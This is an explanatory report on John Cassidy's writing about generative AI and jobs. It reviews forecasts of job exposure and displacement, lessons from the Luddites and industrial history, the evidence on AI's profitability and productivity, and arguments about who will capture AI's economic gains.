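# John Cassidy on generative AI and the future of employment

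## Who is John Cassidy, and what do forecasts of AI job losses measure?

John Cassidy is a British-American journalist who writes a regular column on economics and politics for The New Yorker. His pieces on AI appear mostly under the heading The Financial Page. According to WGBH's *John Cassidy*, he was born in Leeds in 1963 and became a staff writer at the magazine in 1995, after working as Washington bureau chief and business editor of The Sunday Times of London and as deputy editor of the New York Post. His books cover the internet-stock bubble of the 1990s (*Dot.con*, 2002), the economic thinking behind the housing crash of the 2000s (*How Markets Fail*, 2009, a Pulitzer finalist) and the history of capitalism as its critics saw it (*Capitalism and Its Critics*, May 2025).

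Since 2025 he has also asked what generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request, will do to people's jobs. The main pieces are these:

- **April 2025**, *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution*: what can the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, teach people whose work AI now threatens?
- **25 August 2025**, *The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History*: why, as Cassidy (2025) asks with the early computer age in mind, can a technology spread everywhere and still not show up in the economic figures?
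- **12 January 2026**, *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance*: if AI makes the economy much richer, who will get the money?
- **2 March 2026**, *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?*: could companies build AI that makes workers' skills more valuable, as three MIT economists propose?

Searches turn up no Cassidy column on AI and jobs from 2023 or 2024. By the time he took up the subject, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had published the estimates that framed the debate. Those estimates measure how exposed jobs are to AI, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of unemployment.

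### How an exposure estimate is made

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. To estimate it, economists judge which of each job's tasks AI could handle and add up the results over the whole workforce. If a bookkeeper spends 40% of the week on tasks that AI could do, the job is 40% exposed, but that figure doesn't show whether the employer will eliminate the job, reduce the hours or give the bookkeeper more clients.

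Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs worked this way in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023). They started from a US government database that rates the difficulty of 39 kinds of work activity, on a scale from 1 to 7, in more than 900 occupations. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39, such as gathering information, scheduling and paperwork, up to difficulty 4. Reviewing a budget, rated 4, therefore counted as exposed, while studying international tax law, rated 6, did not. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. They averaged exposure across the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to important and complex tasks, and then weighted the occupations by the number of people in them.

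The report estimated that about two-thirds of jobs in the US and Europe are exposed to some degree. In most of the exposed US occupations, AI could replace between a quarter and a half of the workload. The average across all US workers was about a quarter of current work, with 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in law and 6% in construction. Extending the method to the rest of the world gave the report's largest number, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. This total adds up parts of jobs, so four people whose jobs are each a quarter exposed count as one full-time job, though all four may stay employed.

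The difficulty ceiling is an obvious weak point. In *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, Matuschak noticed that the database rates the difficulty of a market research analyst's information-gathering at 5.35. On his reading of the method, none of that work would count as exposed, though much of it must be easier than the rating suggests. AI could perhaps reduce a large team to a small one without changing the estimate. The ceiling also dates from the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and current models do plenty of work above it. But when Hatzius and colleagues raised the ceiling to 6, the exposed share of US work rose only from 25% to 27%. Letting AI work through robots raised the share to 35%.

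The IMF's figures measure something different from Goldman's two-thirds, although they look similar. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of workers worldwide, and about 60% in advanced economies, are in "high-exposure" occupations. It used an index of how far the things AI can do overlap with the abilities an occupation requires, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored above the median occupation. The index therefore ranks occupations against each other, for example placing telemarketers above dishwashers, but doesn't measure what share of a telemarketer's work AI could do. The 60% mostly reflects the large number of people who work in offices in rich countries; the share in low-income countries is 26%.

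### From exposure to displacement

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or program now does its work. Augmentation is the use of AI to make a worker more productive without replacing them. Either could happen to an exposed job, and the two institutions used different rules to sort exposed jobs into these categories.

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman assumed, "for illustration", that AI would probably replace workers in jobs with at least half of their weighted tasks exposed, would assist workers in jobs with 10–49% exposed, and would have no effect on the rest. That put 7% of US employment in the first group, 63% in the second and 30% in the third. The 7% therefore depends on the 50% cut-off, and nobody had observed employers dismissing people once half of their tasks became automatable.

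Cazzaniga and colleagues looked instead at the setting of the work. Judges are highly exposed because AI is good at analysing text, but society is unlikely to let software rule on cases unsupervised, so AI will probably help judges rather than replace them. Clerical workers are also highly exposed and have much less of this protection. In advanced economies, where 60% of employment is exposed to AI, they estimate that 27% is in jobs that AI is more likely to support and 33% is in jobs where it is more likely to take over tasks. This seems a better way to sort jobs than a fixed cut-off, though it relies on guesses about what the public will accept, which the IMF economists expect to change.

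Neither rule deals with what happens to a job when AI takes over only part of it. Neil Thompson of MIT argued on a Goldman Sachs podcast recorded in June 2026 that the outcome depends on which part is automated. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading. Fewer people could do what was left, and those who could earned more. Pay and headcount can therefore move in opposite directions in two jobs with the same exposure score.

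### Goldman's later forecasts

Goldman's later work estimates displacement from productivity instead of the 50% cut-off. Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the 2023 report, and his colleague Sarah Dong assume that full adoption of AI by firms will raise output per worker by 15%. They multiply this by the number of jobs that past technologies displaced for each point of productivity they added. In January 2026 this method gave an estimated loss of 6–7% of US jobs over the adoption period, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Humans could go the way of horses*. The same paper put the share of work hours that AI could automate at 25% and forecast that unemployment would peak about 0.6 percentage points higher than otherwise, or about 1 million people.

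Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) had given the same central figure of 6–7%, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. By June 2026 Briggs had raised his own estimate to 9% of workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. The 15% productivity figure had not changed, so the whole increase, about 4 million people, must come from a change in the historical ratio of displaced workers to productivity gains. In the new forecast, each 1% of extra productivity displaces about 0.6% of workers, up from a little over 0.4% in January.

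### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, disputes the size of the productivity gain. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and he thought even that might be too high. In its 2023 report, Goldman projected that output per worker would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster for a decade, which adds up to roughly 15%. The two measures differ, but not by nearly enough to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

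Acemoglu's calculation rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affected a tenth of all tasks and made them a tenth cheaper, productivity would rise by 1%. The same formula shows where he and Goldman disagree. If AI affected a quarter of all work, as Goldman's exposure figure would allow, a total gain of 0.66% would mean an average saving of only 2.6% on each task, which seems far too low for a tool that can do the task at all. So they probably disagree mostly about how much of the exposed work firms will hand over to AI within ten years. Thompson's account of adoption supports this reading, since a system may be capable of a task but lack access to the records it needs, or cost more to run than it saves.

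Two further assumptions raise Goldman's estimate. One is that its ten-year period begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Hatzius and colleagues note that the electric motor and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach that level. Acemoglu's estimate covers the coming decade, so they could both be right if the boom arrives late.

The other concerns workers who keep their jobs. When Hatzius and colleagues reran their model with no displacement, the annual boost fell only from 1.5 points to 1.2, so most of the gain they predict comes from augmentation. Their evidence for augmentation is a handful of studies of firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity typically grew 2–3 points a year faster. They concede that such results are hard to extrapolate. Early adopters are presumably the firms with the most to gain, so this looks like the weakest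 part of Goldman's estimate.

Acemoglu's productivity forecast is lower than Briggs's, but he is in some respects more worried about jobs. On the June 2026 podcast he expected net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years, and larger ones over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers. Briggs expects more people to lose their current jobs, but he expects all of those losses to be temporary, because new kinds of work have accounted for about 85% of US job growth over the past 80 years. Acemoglu replies that no law of economics makes job creation keep pace with job destruction, and that it has not done so for much of the period since the late 1970s. The 2023 Goldman report reproduced his evidence on this point and acknowledged that AI's direct effect on the demand for labour could be negative at first.

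### Why speed matters

How much harm these losses would do depends heavily on how quickly they come, not only on their total. Bloomberg Tax's *Who's Afraid of an AI Jobs-Apocalypse?* (2024) put the US workforce at 168 million people, so 6.5%, the middle of Goldman's January range, is about 11 million jobs. That would be 1.1 million jobs a year if the losses were spread over ten years, or 5.5 million a year over two.

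For comparison, Briggs estimates that the US economy destroys about 29 million jobs in an ordinary year and creates about 30 million. An extra 1.1 million losses would add about 4% to the jobs normally destroyed, which would be painful for the people affected but hard to see in the national figures. An extra 5.5 million would add 19%. For his larger June forecast, he says that a 5% rise in job creation would be enough to reabsorb everyone. That is 1.5 million extra jobs a year, which does come to 15 million over a decade. If the same losses came within two years, job creation would have to rise by 25%.

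Unemployment responds in a similar way. Goldman's 2025 analysis found that in the past each extra percentage point of productivity growth from new technology raised the US jobless rate by about 0.3 points, and that the effect disappeared after two years. A 15% gain over ten years is 1.5 points a year, so unemployment would rise by a little under half a point. If the same gain came in two years, the rise would be about 2.25 points, or nearly 4 million people out of work at once. That estimate assumes the rule still holds when productivity grows much faster than it did in the period the rule is based on, and it leaves out how much harder it is to find a job when millions of others are looking too.

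Goldman's own stress tests give similar figures. According to Faster, Please!'s *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), the January paper found that the peak rise in unemployment would double to about 1.2 percentage points if firms adopted AI faster, or if AI displaced more workers than past technologies did. In a combined downside case, the rise reached 2.4 points, or about 4 million people. The reassuring central forecast thus depends on the Goldman economists' assumption that adoption will take about a decade. The IMF's exposure figures don't account for the speed of adoption.

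## How quickly does Cassidy expect AI to change work?

Cassidy expects AI to change the economy as a whole slowly, and some occupations much sooner. He gives no date for either. He comes closest in Parramore's *What's Next for Capitalism*, an interview about his 2025 book, where he says many economists argue that new jobs will replace the ones AI destroys, and "We'll know in 10 or 20 years." He bases his expectations mostly on history, using the textile machines of the 1810s to judge what happens to workers, and steam, electricity and computers to judge how long the change takes.

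### The Luddites

Cassidy's April 2025 essay, printed in the magazine as *Luddite Lessons*, opens with an attack on Rawfolds Mill in West Yorkshire in the early hours of 12 April 1812. The attackers carried muskets, hatchets and blacksmiths' hammers. The mill's owner, William Cartwright, had prepared for them, and two of the attackers died. A couple of weeks later someone shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

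The Yorkshire machines threatened the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface with teasel heads and trimming it with hand shears. Fathers taught the craft to their sons. The new shearing frame needed only one man to turn a crank.

Cassidy argues that the Luddites, whose name is now an insult for people who hate technology, were skilled workers defending their livelihoods, and that their violence had a logic. Few people in Britain could vote before 1867. In the podcast episode *Capitalism and Its Critics*, Cassidy told Klein (2025) that the Luddites began breaking machines only after Parliament had ignored their petitions for help.

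The weavers lost, and the essay's subheading raises the question of whether we can do better. Cassidy thinks we can, mainly because people whose work AI threatens can vote. He told Klein that "a lot of middle-class professionals may turn into Luddites" if the more dire predictions come true, but that they could do it at the ballot box. He could imagine a presidential candidate in 2028 campaigning for tighter control of AI.

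Brian Merchant, a journalist whose history of the Luddites the essay cites, puts more emphasis on power in the workplace. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he describes employers using new technology as leverage to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure. If he is right, some of the harm could come before AI can do a whole job, because employers can threaten to replace workers when bargaining with them.

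In Lehrer's *300 Years of Critiquing Capitalism*, a radio conversation from May 2025, Cassidy said that AI had already started to displace software engineers and programmers, and that doctors and teachers could follow. He accepted that capitalism has created more jobs than it has destroyed over the very long term, but said this is no help to "the people who are caught at the short end of the wedge".

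Cassidy also told Parramore that this time might be harder because AI is mainly aimed at services, which now make up roughly 80% of the US economy. When machines replaced factory workers, the service economy expanded and employed people who had lost their jobs. It's less obvious where workers displaced by AI would go.

### What happened to the weavers

The handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home or in small workshops, are a good test of Cassidy's reading because historians have a long record of their pay. The spinning machines of the 1770s helped them at first by making yarn cheap, which raised demand for weaving, and many home spinners who lost their work became weavers. The power loom arrived about a generation later. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, one loom could produce as much as 10 to 20 handweavers, and the factories created few new jobs. Handloom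 weavers' average pay fell 59%, from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820.

In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use this history to argue that higher productivity does not automatically benefit workers. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of their research, the weavers earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820. Adjusted for prices, the weavers' wages dropped to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling.

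Employment fell much later than pay. In 1820 there were still twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, and the number of weavers didn't fall until the 1830s, after they had been going hungry for more than a decade. If AI followed the same course, falling pay would be an earlier warning than job losses.

Many weavers stayed because they disliked the factories, where conditions were terrible and they would have lost control of their hours. The factories also grew too slowly to employ many of them, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. The power loom may not explain the whole fall in pay, since the spinning boom had drawn so many people into weaving.

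Even David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could make workers worse off.

Cassidy described to Klein what historians call "Engels' Pause", roughly the first 50 years of the Industrial Revolution in Britain, when productivity rose but wages failed to keep pace. Later, unions formed, demand for labour grew and wages caught up. Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn't always good*, thinks the Luddites were wrong because everyone ended up better off, though he doesn't assume this holds for every technology. Cassidy agrees about the long run. But even cotton factory workers saw little real wage growth between 1806 and 1835, according to Knowable Magazine. A weaver who was 30 at the start of that period would have been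 nearly 60 by the end, so the Luddites seem to have judged their own prospects correctly.

### AI everywhere except in the profits

Four months after the Luddite essay, Cassidy took up the question of timing in *The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History* (2025). He began with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had bought many computers, yet US output per worker had stagnated for more than a decade. This became known as the productivity paradox. Some economists blamed bad management, some blamed faulty measurement, and others thought computers were less important than steam or electricity.

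Cassidy thought that generative AI might be producing a new version of the paradox. He cited a survey from June and July 2025 in which economists at Stanford, Clemson and the World Bank found that 45.6% of workers were using AI tools. But he also cited a report linked to the MIT Media Lab, according to which 95% of organisations were getting no return from their investments in generative AI.

Both findings can be true, because people can find a tool useful without their employer earning more money. But the evidence for the 95% figure is much weaker than the publicity suggested.

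### The 95% study

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences. They counted a project as a success if it had moved beyond the pilot stage and produced measurable results, with financial returns assessed six months after the pilot. For custom tools, users or executives had to describe a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

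The 5% who succeeded, and hence the 95% who supposedly failed, appear to come from these figures:

| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

As Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours pointed out, 80% of the organisations never piloted a custom tool, so they can't have failed at it. Of those that did pilot one, a quarter succeeded. The test was also strict, since a project counted as a failure if it broke even or would become profitable in its second year. And if the 5% comes from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three companies.

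In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) quoted Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% figure came from. Werbach also noticed that a project could fail the report's test and still earn something, so failing did not necessarily mean "zero return". Raynovich's own database of more than 130 companies shows plenty of gains, but he concedes that he looked for successes.

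The authors also had a stake in the result. They concluded that most AI tools fail because the tools don't remember or learn, and that the remedy is AI agents that do. Wiblin found that all four authors were working on such agents, and the report recommends their own project, NANDA.

Challapally and colleagues list several limits of their study. Companies willing to discuss their AI problems may be unusual, definitions of success varied, and six months may be too short for complex systems. Few readers could have known about these limits, because the report was hard to obtain. Fortune (2025), whose story made the figure famous, also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report.

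Cassidy handled the report more carefully than most. He gave the correct number of interviews, explained its test of success, and told readers that it was more nuanced than some of the coverage. He also tried to reach two of its authors, who didn't reply. But he repeated the claim about 95% of organisations without mentioning that most of them had never tried a custom tool.

Other evidence supports a milder version of his point. Three days after its first story, Fortune reported an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. Cassidy cited the consulting firm Akkodis, which found that the share of chief executives who were "very confident" in their AI plans fell from 82% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. Many companies were clearly struggling to make money from AI in mid-2025, but nobody had shown that nearly all were.

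Cassidy left out some of the report's findings about jobs. Challapally and colleagues saw no broad layoffs, but executives at companies that had used AI successfully described cuts of 5–20% in customer support and administrative processing. In technology and media, more than 80% of executives expected to hire fewer people within two years. With such a small sample, these findings are little more than anecdotes, but they fit Cassidy's picture of change that is slow overall but fast in a few places.

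### Why faster workers don't mean richer companies

Cassidy was not arguing that AI is useless. He cited three pieces of research from 2023 that had found real gains, and the gains were large:

- **Writing.** Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.
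- **Coding.** Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster.
- **Customer support.** Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced resolved 34% more.

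The tools in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and each study covers one kind of task. Suppose an employee spends a fifth of the week writing and AI cuts that time by 40%, which saves 8% of the week, or about three hours. The company profits only if the employee does something valuable with the saved time or if the company pays for fewer hours. An employee who uses a personal ChatGPT account without telling anyone may go home earlier instead.

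Challapally and colleagues found that staff at over 90% of the organisations they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the organisations had bought a subscription. Wiblin thinks a competent manager should be able to turn this private use into profit, as a delivery firm does with faster vans. That seems right eventually, but the manager first has to know about the time saved and then reorganise the work around it.

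### Steam, electricity and the J-curve

Cassidy's historical argument centres on reorganisation. Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies, because most of the economy can use them. Such technologies reach their full effect only once people have built the infrastructure, skills and products that go with them. Cassidy notes that 30 years after James Watt invented his steam engine in 1769, water wheels still drove most British cotton factories, partly because coal was hard to transport. Steam railways solved that problem in the early 19th century. Computers also took time to have their full effect. US productivity growth finally picked up from 1996 to 2003, which many economists credited to information technology, and then fell back.

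A new technology can lower measured productivity at first, because firms spend time and money on retraining staff and redesigning work. Measured productivity rises later, when these changes produce results, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

Cassidy's evidence that AI follows this curve is a study of US manufacturers, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of businesses about 2017 and 2021. Among otherwise similar plants, they found that productivity was 1.33% lower where AI use was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average user and a fairly heavy one.

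Plants that choose AI may differ from others in ways a survey misses, so the researchers also used a statistical method to isolate AI's effect, and estimated a loss of about 44%. They apply that figure only to plants on the margin of adopting AI and warn against treating it as typical. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at around 60 points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Because the estimate changed so much between drafts, it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

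The J-curve is more believable because McElheran and colleagues could see the disruption in detail. Plants that adopted AI piled up half-finished goods, bought industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management routines that had worked well. The early adopters that survived later grew faster than other firms. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years, while employment in the whole sector shrank by 1.5%.

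This tells us little directly about ChatGPT, because the surveys predate it and the AI they covered did things like forecasting demand and spotting defects in photographs of products. Only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, according to McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*. The performance data stop in 2022, so they can't show that manufacturers were on the downward part of a curve in 2025, as Cassidy suggested they might be. The study does support his more general point that buying AI is the easy part. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) offer some more recent support in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*. They found that better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, but not robots or specialised software.

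### Who changes first

Cassidy also expected a slow start because much of the economy has little immediate use for generative AI. Leisure and hospitality, retail, construction, real estate and the care of children and older people employ about fifty million Americans, around 30% of the US workforce. He didn't think these sectors seemed likely to change early. This share is a rough guide, since estate agents write listings and retailers answer customers' emails, but most of the work involves being physically present.

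The other 70% includes the workers Cassidy was worried about. In a parenthesis near the end of his column, which was about disappointing profits, he warned that workers whose skills AI can copy had "ample reason to be alarmed", as some entry-level programmers were already finding. An economy-wide average can barely move while one occupation changes completely, just as British wages stayed flat overall while the weavers' pay collapsed.

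### Could AI spread faster than steam?

A slow start is weak evidence of how large the final effect will be. If 1% of firms use a technology and the number doubles every year, only 8% use it after three years, and it barely shows in national statistics, but after six years 64% do. The J-curve makes the early effect look even smaller, because the costs of adoption show up before the benefits. Financial failure isn't reliable evidence of a small final effect either. EconoFact points out that many earlier technologies went through busts and still became foundational, and Cassidy makes the same point about the internet, whose biggest winners mostly emerged after the crash of 2000.

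But a disappointing technology would look the same in its early years as one that pays off later. Cassidy allows that generative AI in its 2025 form may not have been all that its promoters claimed. If the technology does pay off, the firms that persist with it should eventually pull ahead, but in August 2025 it was too early to know whether they would.

The best argument that AI will spread faster than steam or electricity is that most of the infrastructure already exists. A mill owner had to buy an engine and get coal delivered, but an office worker needs only a browser, and a software supplier can give every customer a better model overnight. Nearly half of workers were using AI less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas steam had not taken over the cotton mills after thirty years. Some companies can also reorganise quickly. In the study by Challapally and colleagues, the most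 successful mid-sized firms went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, though large firms took nine months or more.

The technology has also changed since Cassidy's column. The users he quoted complained that AI forgot their preferences and repeated its mistakes. At the end of 2025, companies began buying AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, spending rose so fast that Anthropic had trouble providing enough server capacity. If agents can take over some of the work of reorganising a business, such as connecting old databases or rewriting procedures, they would shorten the delay that Cassidy's argument depends on.

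Steam engines couldn't do that, so the historical comparison probably makes AI look slower than it will be, though the comparison still has some value. Thompson writes that by the second quarter of 2026, some companies were asking whether the agents justified bills running into the millions. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *At some point you've got to make money* that Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, was still asking when the investment would pay off, as he had been for two years. Companies have adopted AI much faster than they adopted steam, but they are learning to profit from it much more slowly than they are adopting it.

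Workers can still lose their jobs to AI during that delay, well before the technology makes their employers any money. The manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied cut staff during the early dip, while their productivity and profits were still falling.

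## Who does Cassidy think will gain from AI, and can workers share in it?

Cassidy thinks that if AI replaces workers on a large scale, most of the gains will go to its owners, at least until voters make governments redistribute them. In his August column, he had asked why AI wasn't yet making companies richer. He went on to consider who would get the money if it did in *The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance*, published on 12 January 2026.

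According to a student's summary on the Eastern Michigan University course blog Writing, Rhetoric, and AI, Cassidy argued that AI could concentrate income among corporations, eliminate jobs and reduce wages. He also discussed competing views and possible policies. *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker on the Economics of A.I*, from the think tank ICLE, reproduces a paragraph in which Cassidy reports two replies to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel.

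These accounts describe the column's subject and some of its sources, but not how likely Cassidy thinks this future is. He is clearer in interviews. In The UnPopulist's *How the Right and the Left Converged Against Capitalism*, he said that if AI displaced workers en masse, the wealth they used to earn would go to "the owners of the AI technology". In EconoFact's *Capitalism Through the Centuries* (2026), recorded for April, he expected significant displacement but was "sort of skeptical" that it would be massive.

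### Trammell and Patel's argument

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing unless wars or redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, has always needed workers to use it. When owners accumulated more of it, each extra unit earned less and wages rose. For example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. But if robots can use the hammers too, extra capital no longer has to earn less, and capital's share of income could rise towards 100%.

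The result would be very unequal because few people own much capital. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to an AI-run economy. Ordinary savers also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

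Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. For US incomes it is 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the US figure would be about 0.75. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### How the labour share can fall while wages rise

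The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers. Whether it falls as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

Economists usually model this with a production function in which output Y depends on capital K and labour L. The elasticity is σ, and a sets the weight of capital:

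Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If capital and labour each earn what an extra unit adds to output, then:

capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

As an illustration that is not Cassidy's, suppose each worker produces $90,000 a year and two-thirds of it goes to wages, so capital income is half of labour income. Capital per worker then rises sixteenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, the exponent on capital per worker is ½ and the ratio of capital income to labour income rises fourfold, to 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 1/32.

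| Per worker | Start | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $90,000 | $360,000 | $131,000 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $120,000 | $127,000 |
| Income of capital owners | $30,000 | $240,000 | $4,000 |
| Labour share | 67% | 33% | 97% |

The wage roughly doubles in both cases, so pay can rise even when the labour share falls. The two cases differ mainly in what the owners get. Trammell and Patel compare the low-elasticity case to a desert where oasis owners keep digging new oases until the desert becomes a swamp. They have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total.

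The economy so far looks more like the low-elasticity case. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies, with 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. They forecast that AI will push the elasticity above 1, but past data can't show whether it will.

### When wages would fall

In this model, extra capital alone never lowers wages. At worst, if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, wages stay the same. But wages can fall when a new technology lets capital take over workers' tasks.

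In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, if AI halves the weight of labour in production, from two-thirds to one-third, before anyone has built more capital, output stays at $90,000 but the wage drops from $60,000 to $30,000. Capital per worker then has to rise more than sixfold to restore the wage, and by that time output per worker has quadrupled. Krugman calls this kind of change "capital-biased" and points out that David Ricardo had recognised the danger by the time he changed his mind about machinery.

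Wages could also fall if AI could do any task and kept getting cheaper. No employer would pay a person much more than the price of a machine that does the same work, so sufficiently cheap and capable AI would push wages towards zero, as *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* argues. Trammell and Patel don't predict this, and they note that wages may be very high even under full automation. Their essay therefore doesn't establish that wages will fall, as Cassidy's column reportedly warned they could.

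### Economists' replies to Trammell and Patel

Cassidy reported that critics mostly objected to the assumption that capital can perfectly replace labour. The essay's argument also holds if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1 and capital keeps accumulating.

Brian Albrecht, ICLE's chief economist, doubts that capital will keep accumulating. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but not that it will reach 100%. People invest only while the return covers their equipment's loss in value and pays them for waiting. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly. If the hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% for waiting, new capital must earn at least 33% a year, however much capital already exists. Once the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or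 80%.

This is a good reply to the claim that workers' share will vanish, but it does little to answer Cassidy's concern. If capital's share stopped rising at 70%, workers' share would still be only about half what it is now.

Albrecht also thinks that Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a progressive global tax on capital, would hurt workers. Savers would invest less until pre-tax returns had risen enough to offset the tax. Firms would then have less equipment per worker, and wages would fall. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think limiting inequality is worth it. They disagree with Albrecht partly because he is concerned with the decades in which most people still live on wages, while they are concerned with a later economy in which hardly anyone does.

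Séb Krier, the other critic Cassidy cited, argued that people will still pay for human work when a machine could do it more cheaply, as they do for concerts and Olympic races. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, extends this argument to ordinary jobs in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Patel. AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork while patients still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis. Imas has some experimental evidence. People offered much more for an art print when they believed a person had made it, but their offers dropped sharply if there were 500 copies. The number of copies made no difference to offers for AI-made prints.

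In the same interview, Trammell replied by imagining a Mongolian economist in 1400 who foresaw that machines would make horses, yogurt and yurts cheap. That economist might have predicted that people would end up spending all their money on singers. In fact, people invented new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same with AI, though he said it could go either way. The disagreement is about what people will want when they are much richer, and Imas says economists lack the data to settle it.

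### The Citrini scenario

Cassidy's column of 2 March 2026, *Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?*, begins with a fall in the share prices of companies that AI might disrupt, including Salesforce, CrowdStrike and Charles Schwab. Investors had wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off their value, according to the opening paragraph, which RealClearBooks reprinted. The selling spread after Citrini Research, a little-known financial-research firm, posted a "thought exercise" set in 2028. In it, white-collar unemployment soars, the unemployed spend less, and the economy falls into a financial crisis and a recession.

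Cassidy takes seriously the question of who would buy the goods if workers couldn't afford them. He told The UnPopulist that economists had worried about it since the late 19th century. But the money a company saves on wages goes to shareholders, to AI suppliers or, through lower prices, to customers. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of it than the workers did and new investment doesn't fill the gap. That could happen because rich people save more of their income, and it is more likely if the change is sudden.

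The fall in share prices also suggests that AI can hurt owners as well as workers. If businesses use AI to write their own software, Salesforce's shareholders and staff both lose money.

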